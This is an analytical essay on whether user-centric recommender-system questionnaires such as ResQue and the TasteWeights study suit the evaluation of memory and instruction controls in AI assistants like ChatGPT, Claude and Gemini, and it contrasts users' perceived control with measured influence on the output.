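# Should the user-centric evaluation of recommender systems guide how steerable AI assistants are evaluated?

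## How users steer assistants, and how a feeling of control is measured

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini carry information about their users from one conversation to the next. Users can change much of this information by writing standing instructions and correcting or deleting stored facts, and they can turn storage off. These assistants are steerable, meaning that users can change their later behaviour through instructions, stored memories, a profile or settings. To test whether this steering works, evaluators can borrow from research on recommender systems, which choose films, songs or products for users. Researchers in that field built questionnaires, such as ResQue, that measure a user's sense of control, understanding, trust and satisfaction separately.

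Ellis (2026) tested Gemini's controls with a harmless fact in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, a guide for the technology site Android Authority. In a conversation in Afrikaans, she asked the assistant to remember that she had two cats. The fact appeared in English in her Memory summary, which shows what Gemini has stored about a user. After she typed a request to remove it, Gemini could no longer tell her how many cats she had, but it still referred to a change she had made about cats.

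Most users would feel in control at this point, but a direct question about cats is the easiest test. Suppose Ellis asks next week for help finding a flat. If the information about the cats is gone, Gemini should answer as it would answer a stranger. If some of it remains, for instance in the original Afrikaans chat, the answer may still favour landlords who accept pets. Ellis would find this hard to notice, with only one list of flats and nothing to compare it with.

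Researchers could evaluate these controls with the recommender questionnaires, which already measure whether people feel able to direct a system and the effects of that feeling. They could instead test only the assistant's behaviour, by checking whether its output changes when a user edits an instruction or a memory. Or they could measure both, for the same person and the same edit, and study where the results do not match.

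### The controls in late 2026

The simplest control is a text box. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes custom instructions, which the user writes to tell the assistant what to know and how to respond, from memory, which builds up across conversations and other sources. Google has a similar box called "Instructions for Gemini", or "Saved info" in some regions. In *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, Google suggests entries such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car". Users see exactly what they typed, and it stays until they delete it. Assistants generally add this text to the language model's input along with the request. This doesn't change the model itself, so other parts of the input can outweigh an instruction.

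Saved memories look similar to the user but are created differently. OpenAI introduced them in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, its 2026 announcement of a new memory system. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation and mostly on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The user saw a list of separate items and could delete any of them. ChatGPT still offers that list to some users as a "legacy" option.

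Claude's current memory is also a list. Its entries are short files that Anthropic calls topics. A user can open, edit or delete each one, and according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a correction applies to every later conversation. Claude adds topics while the user chats, whether or not the user asks it to. By default it leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects. Users can switch these on, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves something about them. Claude does not save some information, such as government ID numbers and immigration status, even if the user asks it to.

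Users do not write an inferred profile themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, "dreaming", that composes memories from a user's past chats. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that in early June 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a version that also revises memories as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. Gemini's Memory setting also draws on saved chats to produce what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* calls "personalized insights". In February 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported, Google started extending the use of past chats to free users everywhere except Europe. Those users saw a single on-off switch above the instructions box. Claude can also search old conversations on paid plans. It finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The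 search appears as a step in the chat.

A switch shows the user very little of what a profile contains, so the companies have added memory summaries. ChatGPT's summary is a readable overview in which the user can highlight a passage and correct it, or select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT bring the matter up less often but leaves the original source in place. OpenAI also warns that the summary may omit details, including some from sources it does not display individually. Gemini's Memory summary, described on its release in November in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026), sorts facts under headings such as work, relationships and interests and keeps a history of changes. Google officially offers it only to paying adults in the United States, although Keverenge and Ellis both got it working on free accounts abroad. Anthropic makes a stronger promise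 in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, telling users that the topic list holds everything Claude remembers. If a questionnaire asks people whether they can see what the assistant knows about them, a Claude user and a ChatGPT user may both say yes, but on the companies' own accounts only the Claude user would be fully right.

All three products also offer a conversation that leaves no lasting trace in memory. In Claude this is an incognito chat, opened by clicking a ghost icon. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours and does not train its models on them. ChatGPT has the most detailed version, in which the user decides before starting whether to let the chat read existing memories and custom instructions or to block them by selecting "Unpersonalized". The user cannot change this choice once the conversation has begun. Even then, OpenAI may use some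 safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations.

The same action, such as deleting a chat, can have different effects in different assistants. Google tells Gemini users to delete a chat if they want it to stop being used for personalisation. In Claude's current memory, entries that came from a chat remain after the chat is deleted, and the user has to delete them separately. In the older version of Claude's memory, which Anthropic still provides on Enterprise plans, deleting a chat removes its contents from memory within 24 hours. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and then to check the summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps for other copies. Someone who moves between assistants can easily do what worked in the last one and leave the information stored.

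Users also can't always tell from an assistant's answers whether a control has worked. ChatGPT may list "Sources" under a response, such as a past chat or an email, but OpenAI says they may not show every factor that shaped it. Google acknowledges that Gemini's label for saved info sometimes appears incorrectly. Asking the assistant is also unreliable. Ellis found that Gemini's replies about what it had stored were inconsistent and did not always reveal the full extent. Google says that if a user deletes an email in Gmail, Gemini's answers may not reflect the deletion until days later, so a control that works could fail a test done the same day.

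### The vocabulary of the questionnaires

A feeling of control has no unit and no instrument that reads it directly. Researchers call such a quality a construct: they infer it from several questionnaire items that ought to rise and fall together. An invented example is enough to explain the rest of the vocabulary. Say 400 people use an assistant's memory page for a week and then respond to three statements:

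- "I can get the assistant to answer the way I want."
- "I feel in charge of what the assistant uses about me."
- "I know how to change the assistant's behaviour when I dislike it."

Users rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Any one statement is a poor measure of perceived control. Answers to the third, for example, partly reflect how good people are with settings menus. What the answers to all three have in common is probably a better measure.

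A factor loading measures how strongly an item reflects that common part. On the usual standardised scale, it works like a correlation between the item and the construct. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in people's answers to that item that the construct explains. If the three loadings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the construct explains 81, 64 and 49 percent of the variation in the respective items. The rest comes from noise or other influences on people's answers.

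Reliability is the consistency of the set as a whole. The most common figure, Cronbach's alpha, rises with the number of items and with their average correlation, and for these loadings it comes to about 0.84. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The average variance extracted is simply the mean of the squared loadings:

(0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.65

By convention it should be at least 0.5, which means that the construct explains more of the answers than everything else put together.

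Three items on trust could be added to the three on control. Trust here means a user's belief that the system can be relied on, whether or not the user acts on its advice. Someone who likes the assistant may tick "agree" for every item, and in that case all six items measure a single attitude. Discriminant validity is evidence that the two sets of items measure different constructs. A common test for it, which Claes Fornell and David Larcker proposed in 1981, requires the square root of each construct's average variance extracted to exceed the construct's correlation with any other construct. Taking the square root puts the two numbers on the same scale. The square root is about 0.80 for control, and suppose it is 0.77 for trust. If control and trust correlate at 0.60, they pass the test. If they correlate at 0.85, they fail because each construct has more in common with the other than with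 its own items, and a finding that "control increases trust" may reflect little more than how much people like the assistant.

After validating the constructs, researchers use a structural equation model to study how they affect one another. The model estimates the constructs from the questionnaire items and, at the same time, the paths between the constructs. In these questionnaires, transparency means how well users say they understand why the system produced its output. A path coefficient of 0.50 from transparency to perceived control means that people who score one standard deviation higher on transparency score, on average, half a standard deviation higher on control, with any other predictors in the model held constant.

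Mediation occurs when one construct affects another through a third. Suppose the path from transparency to control is 0.50 and the path from control to trust is 0.40. The indirect effect of transparency on trust is then 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. If transparency also has a direct effect of 0.10, the total effect is 0.30, and two thirds of it goes through control. A designer would conclude that explanations build trust mostly by making people feel able to act on them.

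A one-off survey alone can't show that perceived control increases trust, because a model in which trust increases perceived control may fit the answers just as well. If researchers give a memory page to a random half of the users, they can attribute any difference in perceived control to the page. The link from perceived control to trust would still rest on correlation, because the experiment randomizes access to the page, not perceived control itself.

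A more basic limit is that every figure in this example comes from the questionnaire answers users ticked. Suppose the delete button on the memory page were a placebo control, which appeared to work but deleted nothing. If users believed it worked, the loadings, the reliability and the paths could all come out the same. Good values on these tests mean that researchers have measured a belief well, but not that the belief is true.

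### Perceived control and actual influence

Perceived control is how far a user feels able to direct the system, as the user reports it in a questionnaire. Actual influence is the difference a user's edit makes to the system's output, compared with the same request without the edit. For any feature of an answer that an evaluator can check, such as whether a recipe is free of meat, it takes the form of a subtraction:

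influence = P(feature | request, with edit) − P(feature | request, without edit)

Here P is the probability that an answer has the feature. Google's sample instruction about vegetarian recipes can serve as an example, again with invented numbers. An evaluator asks for a dinner idea 100 times with the instruction and 100 times without it. If 96 answers are meatless with the instruction and 31 without it, the instruction has an influence of 65 percentage points. The evaluator has to repeat the request because assistants generate text partly at random, so identical requests can produce different answers.

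This definition depends mainly on the comparison with the unedited case. A user might save the same instruction but also type "vegetarian" into every request. Nearly every recipe would be meatless with or without the saved instruction, so its influence on those requests would be close to zero, yet the user would be satisfied and have good reason to think the instruction works. Ordinary users almost never see how the assistant would have responded without the instruction. The closest option is probably an unpersonalised temporary chat in ChatGPT, where they can repeat the request without memories or instructions, but this removes all of them at once and so cannot isolate the effect of a single edit.

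OpenAI's own evaluations of memory look at output. Its announcement of the new system compares answers with and without memory. When asked what to buy for underwater flash photography, ChatGPT without memory gives a general checklist, while with memory it names a trigger that fits the user's camera housing. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's score for following personal preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent, and its score for keeping up with the passage of time rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent. These gains are large, but they are between versions of the memory system. Such scores can also credit answers that would have been right without memory, and they don't measure what happens when a user changes or deletes something.

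Perceived control is rated on an agreement scale, while actual influence is measured in percentage points, so one can't be subtracted from the other. To compare them directly, a researcher has to ask users to estimate an edit's effect, such as how many more of 100 dinner suggestions will be meatless because of their instruction. The calibration gap is the user's estimate minus the measured influence. A user who guesses 90 when the measured figure is 65 has a gap of 25 points.

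Perceived control and influence can each be high or low, and today's controls can plausibly produce all four combinations. Both are high when a Claude user corrects a company's old name in a topic file and finds the new name in the next document. Perceived control is high and influence low when another Claude user deletes a conversation that mentioned their divorce, sees it disappear from the history, and doesn't know that the memory entry made from it is still in use. Perceived control can be low and influence high in ChatGPT, which may use stored details to word its web searches. Someone who updates their home town there may get quite different restaurant suggestions from then on, yet never see the altered search query and report that the memory page does nothing. Both are low when someone deletes an email in Gmail, sees its contents in Gemini the next morning, and reports, accurately at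 least for the moment, that they have no control.

A questionnaire alone would give the two Claude users the same high score. A test of the output alone would distinguish between them, but it would also count the ChatGPT user as a success, even though that user may well stop using the memory page because it seems to do nothing.

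## What recommender research measured about control, transparency, trust and satisfaction

Recommender researchers began asking users about control because their older measure, accuracy, missed too much. They typically measured accuracy by hiding some of a person's ratings, having an algorithm predict them, and checking how close the predictions were. In *Explaining the user experience of recommender systems*, Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues (2012) spelled out the assumption behind this work, which is that a better algorithm produces recommendations that users notice are better, and that those recommendations give users a better experience.

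Both steps can fail. An algorithm can score well by choosing films the user loves but has already seen. Users may not notice that a list has improved, or they may notice and not care. Knijnenburg and colleagues call noticing "perception" and caring "evaluation", and they measure each with separate questions. They also point to studies in which a user's experience depended on how varied the list was, how much the user knew about the products, and how worried the user was about privacy, none of which a prediction score measures.

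### ResQue's questions

ResQue comes from *A User-Centric Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems*, by Pu, Chen and Hu, which appeared in 2011. The name stands for "Recommender systems' Quality of user experience". It has 15 constructs in four layers, and Pu and colleagues expected each layer to influence the next:

- Perceived system qualities: the accuracy, novelty and diversity of the recommendations, the adequacy of the interface, explanation, sufficient information, and interaction adequacy, which means how easily users can tell the system what they like and dislike.
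- Beliefs: ease of use, control, transparency and usefulness.
- Attitudes: overall satisfaction, and confidence and trust.
- Behavioural intentions: the intention to use the recommender again and the intention to buy what it recommends.

Pu and colleagues started with 43 questions and dropped or regrouped those that correlated poorly with the rest. They count 32 in the final version, although their printed table has 31. In July and August 2010 they surveyed 239 people in Europe and Asia. Each person looked for something to buy or enjoy on a website they chose, wrote down at least one recommendation it had made, and answered every question on a scale from 1 to 5. Amazon was the most common choice, with 91 people, ahead of YouTube with 43 and the Chinese film, book and music site Douban with 32. The sample was rather narrow, since 202 of the 239 were women and 150 were students.

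Three statements measure control:

- "I feel in control of modifying my taste profile."
- "The recommender allows me to modify my taste profile."
- "I found it easy to modify my taste profile in the recommender."

These items do well on the usual tests, with loadings from 0.83 to 0.91 and an alpha of 0.855. But all three are about modifying a taste profile, and none covers whether the change altered the recommendations. Someone could strongly agree with all three after editing a profile that the site then ignored. The survey task didn't require people to edit a profile, so some were probably rating their impression of the settings page.

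Pu and colleagues' definition of control also includes customising the recommendations and requesting a new set, but no statement about either remained in the final control scale. When they discuss their results, they write about users who feel in control of making the system recommend the right items. The scale's three statements don't support this claim about the system's output.

They had a better reason to rely on users' reports of accuracy. Their earlier studies had found a strong correlation between how accurate users thought a recommender was and its measured accuracy, and asking users was much easier than measuring. They offer no similar check for control, leaving open whether people who feel able to direct a recommender actually change what it recommends.

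Pu and colleagues merged trust and confidence into one scale, and only one of its four statements mentions trust: "The recommender can be trusted." In the other three, users say that the recommended items convince them, that they expect to like those items, and that the recommender made them more confident in their choice. A high score therefore mostly means that the suggestions look good to users. It is weak evidence that they would, for example, rely on the system to handle personal data as promised.

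### ResQue's path model

Answers about control and trust correlate weakly, at 0.261, and share about 7 percent of their variation. Answers about usefulness and trust correlate at 0.741 and share about 55 percent. This stronger correlation is unsurprising given the wording, since "The recommender gave me good suggestions" counts towards usefulness and "I am confident I will like the items recommended to me" counts towards trust.

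Usefulness and trust still pass the Fornell–Larcker test, but by a smaller margin than the published figures indicate. Pu and colleagues report an average variance extracted of 0.669 for trust, which has a square root of 0.818. However, the squares of the four printed loadings for trust average only 0.59, which gives a square root of 0.77, just above the 0.741 correlation between the two constructs.

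This test did not cover transparency or satisfaction. ResQue measures each with a single statement, as it does five other constructs, and the correlation table includes only the eight constructs with more than one statement. So of the four qualities that matter most here, ResQue's data can show only that control and trust are distinct from each other. The data can't show whether "I understood why the items were recommended to me" measures something separate from a general liking for the site.

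The structural equation model has no direct path from control to trust. Control leads to usefulness (0.19), to transparency (0.20) and to satisfaction (0.14). Usefulness then leads to trust (0.69) and to satisfaction (0.50), and transparency leads to trust (0.14). Together, the two routes give the indirect effect of control on trust:

(0.19 × 0.69) + (0.20 × 0.14) = 0.131 + 0.028 ≈ 0.16

Most of this runs through usefulness. In the model, people who feel more in control trust the recommender more mainly because they find it more useful, and hardly at all because they understand it better. For satisfaction there is a direct path as well:

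0.14 + (0.19 × 0.50) ≈ 0.24

These effects are modest. Control also had almost no correlation with the intention to use the recommender again (0.043), so a company that cared only about return visits would learn little from the control items.

A one-off survey can rule out a model whose paths don't reproduce the correlations between answers. ResQue's model reproduces them well, with a comparative fit index of 0.984, where 1 is a perfect fit, but a good fit doesn't show which construct influences which.

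Another difficulty is that people in this survey rated different websites. If Amazon had both a clearer profile page and a larger catalogue than Douban, Amazon's users would tend to give higher scores for both control and usefulness. The model would then show a path from control to usefulness even if nobody's edits had ever changed a recommendation.

Pu and colleagues nonetheless describe their paths as causal, with some grounds. They chose the qualities in the first layer because earlier controlled experiments had linked them to users' beliefs and attitudes. They also cite Bo Xiao and Izak Benbasat's review of research on shopping recommenders, in which more user control led to more trust and satisfaction. But control is in the second layer of ResQue, so the reason for choosing the first-layer qualities does not apply to it, and the size of its effects comes from the survey alone.

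### A framework for experiments

Knijnenburg and colleagues built their framework around deliberate changes to the system, which a survey lacks. A researcher changes one objective system aspect, such as the algorithm or part of the interface, and keeps everything else the same. The researcher then traces the effect through users' perceptions of the system, their experience of it and their behaviour.

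For example, a music service might introduce an algorithm that offers more varied playlists. The algorithm is the objective aspect, and the perception is whether listeners notice more variety. Their experience covers the system ("this service helps me"), the process of choosing ("this was easy") and the outcome ("I like what I picked"). Behaviour is what the service can log, such as how long people browse. Personal characteristics, such as musical expertise, and situational ones, such as what the listener wants tonight, can affect both experience and behaviour.

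Analysts can misread logs without the questionnaires. When Knijnenburg and colleagues tested the framework in four field trials and two controlled experiments, less browsing indicated that users found the system more effective. An analyst with only the logs might have attributed the drop in browsing to boredom.

The framework is deliberately more abstract than ResQue. It has no fixed list of questions, and Knijnenburg and colleagues suggest ResQue as one place to find them. They criticize ResQue for leaving out the user's characteristics and situation, and for not connecting its constructs to objective features of the system. The second criticism is more serious for testing whether a control works, because ResQue measures only what users think of the control.

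The two frameworks also classify control and trust differently. Knijnenburg and colleagues list both as personal characteristics, alongside demographics and domain knowledge, and list trust again as a situational one. On this view, users bring a level of trust and a sense of control to the system. In ResQue, control is a belief that follows from the system's qualities, and trust is an attitude that follows from beliefs.

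Suppose users of one assistant report much more control than users of another. If perceived control is a personal characteristic, an evaluator comparing the two assistants should adjust for the difference, as for age. But if it results from using the assistant, adjusting for it would remove part of the effect the evaluator set out to measure. Knijnenburg did not always treat perceived control as a personal characteristic. In an experiment he published the same year, it is one of the perceptions that the system produces.

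### The TasteWeights experiment

Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues, in *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders* (2012), ran this experiment on TasteWeights, a system that recommended bands to Facebook users. It gave each of a user's friends a weight based on how much their musical "likes" overlapped with the user's, then scored each band by adding up the weights of the friends who liked it. If the only friends who liked a band had weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the band scored 0.9. The system recommended the ten highest-scoring bands that the user had not already liked.

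The 267 participants, most from the paid-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk, went through two stages. In the control stage, one group adjusted sliders for the bands they liked ("item control"), another adjusted sliders for their friends ("friend control"), and a third skipped the stage. In the inspection stage, half saw only the list of ten recommendations. The other half saw a graph in which they could click on a band to trace it back to the friends who liked it and to their own likes. This made six combinations of conditions. Participants then marked which of the ten bands they already knew, rated each out of five stars and filled in a questionnaire.

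The sliders affected the recommendations. Turning down a friend lowered the score of every band that friend liked, and turning up a band raised the weight of the friends who also liked it. The graph only displayed recommendations that the system had already computed.

The graph and the sliders both made the system easier to understand. In the structural equation model, the graph raised understandability by 0.459 standard deviations, item sliders by 0.428 and friend sliders by 0.668. Each standard deviation of understandability in turn raised perceived control by 0.377 standard deviations. But people spent about 11 seconds less looking at their recommendations with item sliders and 23 seconds less with friend sliders, which reduced the sliders' total effects on understandability to 0.386 and 0.578. Multiplying these totals by 0.377 gives the sliders' effects on perceived control, about 0.15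 and 0.22.

The graph also increased the number of bands people said they already knew by about 0.7 out of ten, even though it didn't change which bands appeared. Knijnenburg and colleagues suggest that seeing a friend's name jogged people's memories, but they allow that some people claimed to know a band because all their friends seemed to. Each recognised band raised perceived control by 0.249, so the extra recognition adds about 0.17 to the graph's effect on perceived control.

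| Change to TasteWeights | Total effect on perceived control | Could it change the recommendations? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation graph | about 0.37 | No |
| Item sliders | about 0.15 | Yes |
| Friend sliders | about 0.22 | Yes |

The graph increased people's sense of control more than the sliders did, even though only the sliders could change the recommendations. This comparison is tentative because Knijnenburg and colleagues did not test the graph against the sliders directly, and the effect of item sliders on understanding narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063). But the graph's own effect is enough to show that people can feel more in control without having more influence over the recommendations. The graph made them feel more in control by showing them how the system worked. It was not a placebo control, since it gave them nothing to set.

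In the model, perceived control increased both the perceived quality of the recommendations (0.770) and satisfaction (0.955), and perceived quality also increased satisfaction (0.410). Recognising bands slightly reduced satisfaction (−0.152), presumably because people had hoped to discover something new. Overall, the graph still raised satisfaction by 0.409.

People with item sliders felt more in control than people without sliders but rated their recommendations slightly lower. The mean star rating was 3.267 with no sliders, 3.146 with item sliders and 3.384 with friend sliders. These differences are small, and the significant difference that Knijnenburg and colleagues report is between the two kinds of slider (p = 0.031), so the ratings don't establish that item sliders made the recommendations worse. They are still a reason not to use perceived control as a proxy for better output.

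Ratings also don't measure a slider's influence on the recommendations, because a slider could replace half of the list with bands the user likes just as much. Knijnenburg and colleagues could easily have measured this influence by rerunning the algorithm for each participant with the sliders at their starting positions and counting how many of the ten bands changed. They don't report having done so. The participants couldn't judge the influence either, because they set the sliders before seeing any recommendations and so had no earlier list to compare.

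The wording of the questionnaire explains part of the close link between control and satisfaction. Knijnenburg, Rao and Kobsa (2012) list all the statements in *Experimental Materials Used in the Study on Inspectability and Control*. The four that measure perceived control are reverse-scored complaints: the user had limited control over how TasteWeights made recommendations, it restricted their choice of music, it was very limited compared with their usual sources, and they would like more control. Somebody who found TasteWeights disappointing might well agree with most of these. The analysis dropped a fifth statement, "I decided which information was used for recommendations", which comes closest to measuring influence.

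On the TasteWeights scale, perceived control correlates at 0.762 with satisfaction and at 0.646 with perceived quality. ResQue's control scale correlates at only 0.284 with usefulness. TasteWeights control and satisfaction narrowly pass the Fornell–Larcker test for whether two scales measure distinct things, since their correlation is slightly below 0.80, the square root of the average variance extracted for control. Both questionnaires use the label "control", but ResQue's scale mostly measures whether people can modify their taste profile, while the TasteWeights scale mostly measures whether they feel restricted by the system. An evaluator who found that "control" strongly predicts satisfaction would need to say which scale the study used.

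The TasteWeights study also doesn't show whether control raises trust in a system. Knijnenburg and colleagues measured trust only as a personality trait, with statements about whether people in general care about others. That trait had almost no correlation with perceived control (0.056).

Finally, the two models put understanding and control in opposite causal order. In ResQue, feeling in control makes a system seem more transparent, while in TasteWeights, understanding the system makes people feel in control. Both models fit their data well. The TasteWeights experiment establishes that the graph improved understanding, because the researchers decided who saw it. But they did not manipulate understanding separately from the graph's other effects, so the experiment does not establish that understanding made people feel in control. The order matters to designers because, if understanding comes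 first, a good explanation could make people feel in control without any new settings.

### Recent studies of control in recommenders

*Investigating the Effects of Different Levels of User Control* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether control produces trust. The experiment used a learning platform that recommends videos on concepts a student has marked as not understood. Ain and colleagues randomly assigned 184 people to four versions, 46 to each. In the basic version, people could only mark concepts. The others added control over the input (choosing and weighting the concepts), the process (choosing the algorithm and the ranking factors) or the output (sorting, saving and rating the videos). The researchers took their statements about control from the TasteWeights questionnaire.

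| Version | Perceived control (1–5) | Transparency (1–5) | Trust (1–7) | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.13 | 3.51 | 4.84 | 3.61 |
| Input controls | 3.51 | 3.74 | 4.97 | 3.81 |
| Process controls | 3.35 | 3.56 | 4.89 | 3.65 |
| Output controls | 2.96 | 3.68 | 4.72 | 3.56 |
| p-value across versions | 0.033 | 0.518 | 0.965 | 0.547 |

Only perceived control differed significantly between versions, and only between the input and output versions. Across all 184 people, those who felt more in control also trusted the system more, with a correlation of 0.57. The experiment doesn't support adding controls to build trust, although a researcher who had surveyed the same people without assigning them to versions might have recommended it.

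The comparison of input and output controls is compatible with a strong effect of control on trust and with no effect. People with input controls scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on perceived control than people with output controls. If the 0.57 correlation between perceived control and trust were entirely causal, their trust should have been about 0.3 standard deviations higher. It was about 0.2 higher, and with 46 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.4 in either direction. A study would need many more people, or controls that change perceived control much more, to distinguish a strong effect from none.

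In written comments, 35 of the 46 people who used the basic version said they had a sense of control, usually because the videos matched the concepts they had marked. One person with input controls described moving the sliders several times to see how the recommended videos changed. That is an informal version of the comparison that defines actual influence, which the TasteWeights participants could not make. However, this study's five main outcomes were all questionnaire scores.

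Smaller studies report larger gains. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), participants rated perceived control at an average of 2.77 for current recommenders and 4.51 for a prototype with more transparent settings. They were comparing a new design with systems they already used, so some of the difference may reflect novelty or a wish to please the researchers. Even so, they were hesitant to trust it, and several said their trust would depend on how well the system worked in practice. One warned that people would be more frustrated if a platform promised control and then performed badly.

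Typed requests seem to please users as well. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a system that lets people steer film recommendations in ordinary language. Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and rate films, tried filters for genre and decade both with and without this system. Their average satisfaction with the recommendations was 5.7 with typed requests and 4.9 without, though nineteen people is a small sample. Typed requests are the control in these studies most like an instruction to an AI assistant.

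Any such control depends on users knowing what to ask for. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) argues that many users sense something is wrong with their feed but can't say which topic or setting is causing it. They would rate their perceived control low even if every setting worked perfectly.

Questionnaires remain the standard method. *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) reviewed 23 studies of recommenders that users talk to and found that 21 relied on self-report and 12 included behavioural measures. These were mostly measures such as the number of turns in a conversation or how often people accepted a recommendation, which don't show what would have happened without the user's input. Researchers still use ResQue and have adapted it for conversational recommenders as CRS-Que. *Multi-view Attention Fusion of Heterogeneous Hypergraph with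 Dynamic Behavioral Profiling* (2026) used a 15-item version of ResQue to evaluate a recommender of learning materials and reported an overall alpha of 0.902. An alpha computed across the whole questionnaire shows that the answers were consistent, but it can't show that the questionnaire's parts measure different things.

A few recent studies look at what controls do to the output. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, built a recommender of political news and tested it on 102 American voters in late 2021. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half also saw the interests and political leanings that the system had on file for them, topic by topic, and could change these with sliders. The system scored each article as follows:

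score = λ × predicted liking + (1 − λ) × match with the profile

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each part counts. The sliders edit the profile directly, so moving one changes the scores by design whenever λ is below 1. Liu and colleagues then compared the top recommendations at the start and end of each session.

Users with sliders steered their feeds in different directions. Those who began with very partisan articles were more likely than the voting-only group to steer towards milder ones, while those who began with mild articles were somewhat more likely to steer towards the extremes. An evaluator who averaged over all users could find little change and conclude that the sliders did nothing, even though many users had moved their feeds a long way. Evaluators therefore have to measure influence against what each user was trying to do. Political diversity fell in both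 the slider and voting-only groups, which might disappoint an advocate of user control.

In a commercial system, a user's edit can be lost at more stages. One component gathers candidate items, another ranks them, and new behaviour keeps updating the profile, so a later inference can override what the user typed without the user noticing. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a live recommender in which users can edit a written profile of their interests. The system gives these edits lasting priority over its own inferences and applies them at every stage, from gathering candidates to final delivery. Its designers treat the effect of edits in production as something to measure. ResQue's taste-profile items do not measure this effect.

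Outside researchers can test a platform's controls without the company's help. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, did this for TikTok's main feed with automated accounts. They trained an account on one topic, such as cooking, and then copied its viewing history to several new accounts. Because the copies started out alike, any later difference between them came from what the researchers had them do next. Some skipped every cooking video, and others marked each one "Not Interested". The researchers followed each account for 200 videos per phase and repeated the experiment five times for each of three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting.

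Skipping videos and pressing "Not Interested" both reduced the unwanted topic, and "Not Interested" usually worked better. But TikTok puts that button in the share menu or behind a long press, where many users may never find it. In the last phase, some accounts stopped doing either and began to watch videos on the topic again. In many cases the topic came to dominate their feeds again, especially for cooking and fitness. This isn't clearly a failure of the control, since watching the videos again could reasonably count as renewed interest, but a user who thought of "Not Interested" as a permanent instruction would still be surprised.

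TikTok users in earlier interview studies complained that the button doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues found that it does have an effect, but they note that an effect an audit can detect may still be smaller than users expect. They used automated accounts, so they could measure the button's influence but not how much influence users believed it had.

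## The case for using the same constructs to evaluate assistants

Editing an assistant's memory is much like editing a recommender's taste profile. In both cases a company keeps a description of the user, partly written by the user and partly inferred, and the system uses it when responding. Someone who tells Claude that they have given up meat and someone who removes horror from their interests on a film site both expect different output from then on. Either person may not find the setting, understand what it does, or believe that it worked. Recommender researchers already have questionnaire items for each of these problems, and evaluators of assistants could adapt them.

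People who hold this view can argue that an assistant's memory page may fail even when its code works perfectly, because a control does little good if people can't find it, don't understand it or don't trust it. Testing the assistant's output would not reveal such a failure. They can make this argument without claiming that feeling in control proves that users have influence.

### What a satisfaction score hides

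*Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* covers 23 studies of conversational recommenders. Eighteen measured satisfaction, more than measured anything else. Six measured trust, five measured control, and only three measured control, transparency and trust together. The studies used 71 different measures, and only 13 studies cited an established questionnaire or framework, which makes their results hard to compare.

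In one of these studies, people received film recommendations from a robot and from a smartphone. Their overall satisfaction did not differ significantly, but they found the robot more transparent and trusted it less (3.45 out of 5, against 3.75 for the phone). A team with only the satisfaction scores would have concluded that the two were about equally good. With the separate scores, the team would know that the robot's explanations were fine but that people trusted it less.

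Another film study compared a version that used only people's objective preferences with one that also used subjective ones. Average satisfaction rose from 4.20 to 4.40, while perceived control fell from 4.28 to 4.19. The drop in control is small and may be noise, since the review lists only a descriptive comparison. Still, a designer who saw both results would check whether the new version had made something harder to change.

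### One failure for each construct

Failures of control, transparency and trust need different fixes. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) report a failure of each in *What should AI forget?*. They first collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted what people wanted forgotten into 15 categories, including health, finances and negative self-image. They then recruited 15 people who used AI at least weekly and had wanted an assistant to forget something. Each person tried two versions of a chat app, using an invented disclosure similar to an incident of their own. The baseline version had eight earlier conversations and an ordinary memory page that already held 12 memories. Participants had to imagine that they didn't want the assistant to keep what they had just told it, and could do whatever they thought would help.

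Only three of the 15 found the memory page. Seven typed a request to forget into the chat, and two deleted the conversation. This is a failure of control, and the obvious fix is to put the control in the conversation, where about half of the group looked for it. A clearer description on the memory page could have helped only the three people who found it.

One participant's complaint about existing assistants shows a failure of transparency. The participant said that the assistants' memory would "just kind of do what it wants to do", losing things the participant wanted to keep and keeping things they didn't. The participant could see that something was going on but couldn't work out the rule. A designer could have the assistant give a reason each time it saves something or leaves it out.

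Another participant did find the memory page, deleted the relevant entries and the conversation itself, and was still unsure whether the assistant could use what the conversation had contained. This person had used all the right controls but still lacked trust, so adding more controls would not have helped. They needed evidence that the deletion had worked, and a deletion process that deserved their trust.

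All three people might well have given the memory feature the same low satisfaction score. A designer who saw only that score would not know whether to move the control, explain it or prove that it works.

Xu and colleagues' second version kept the memory page and added their own filter, FENCE. Users choose which categories of information to protect, and a language model keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory. A banner names the category the model detected. After using each version, participants rated four statements about interpretability (how well they understood and could predict what the memory would do) and two about trust. Xu and colleagues took both sets from an existing questionnaire on trust in automation and reworded them to cover only memory management. They measured usability and mental effort separately.

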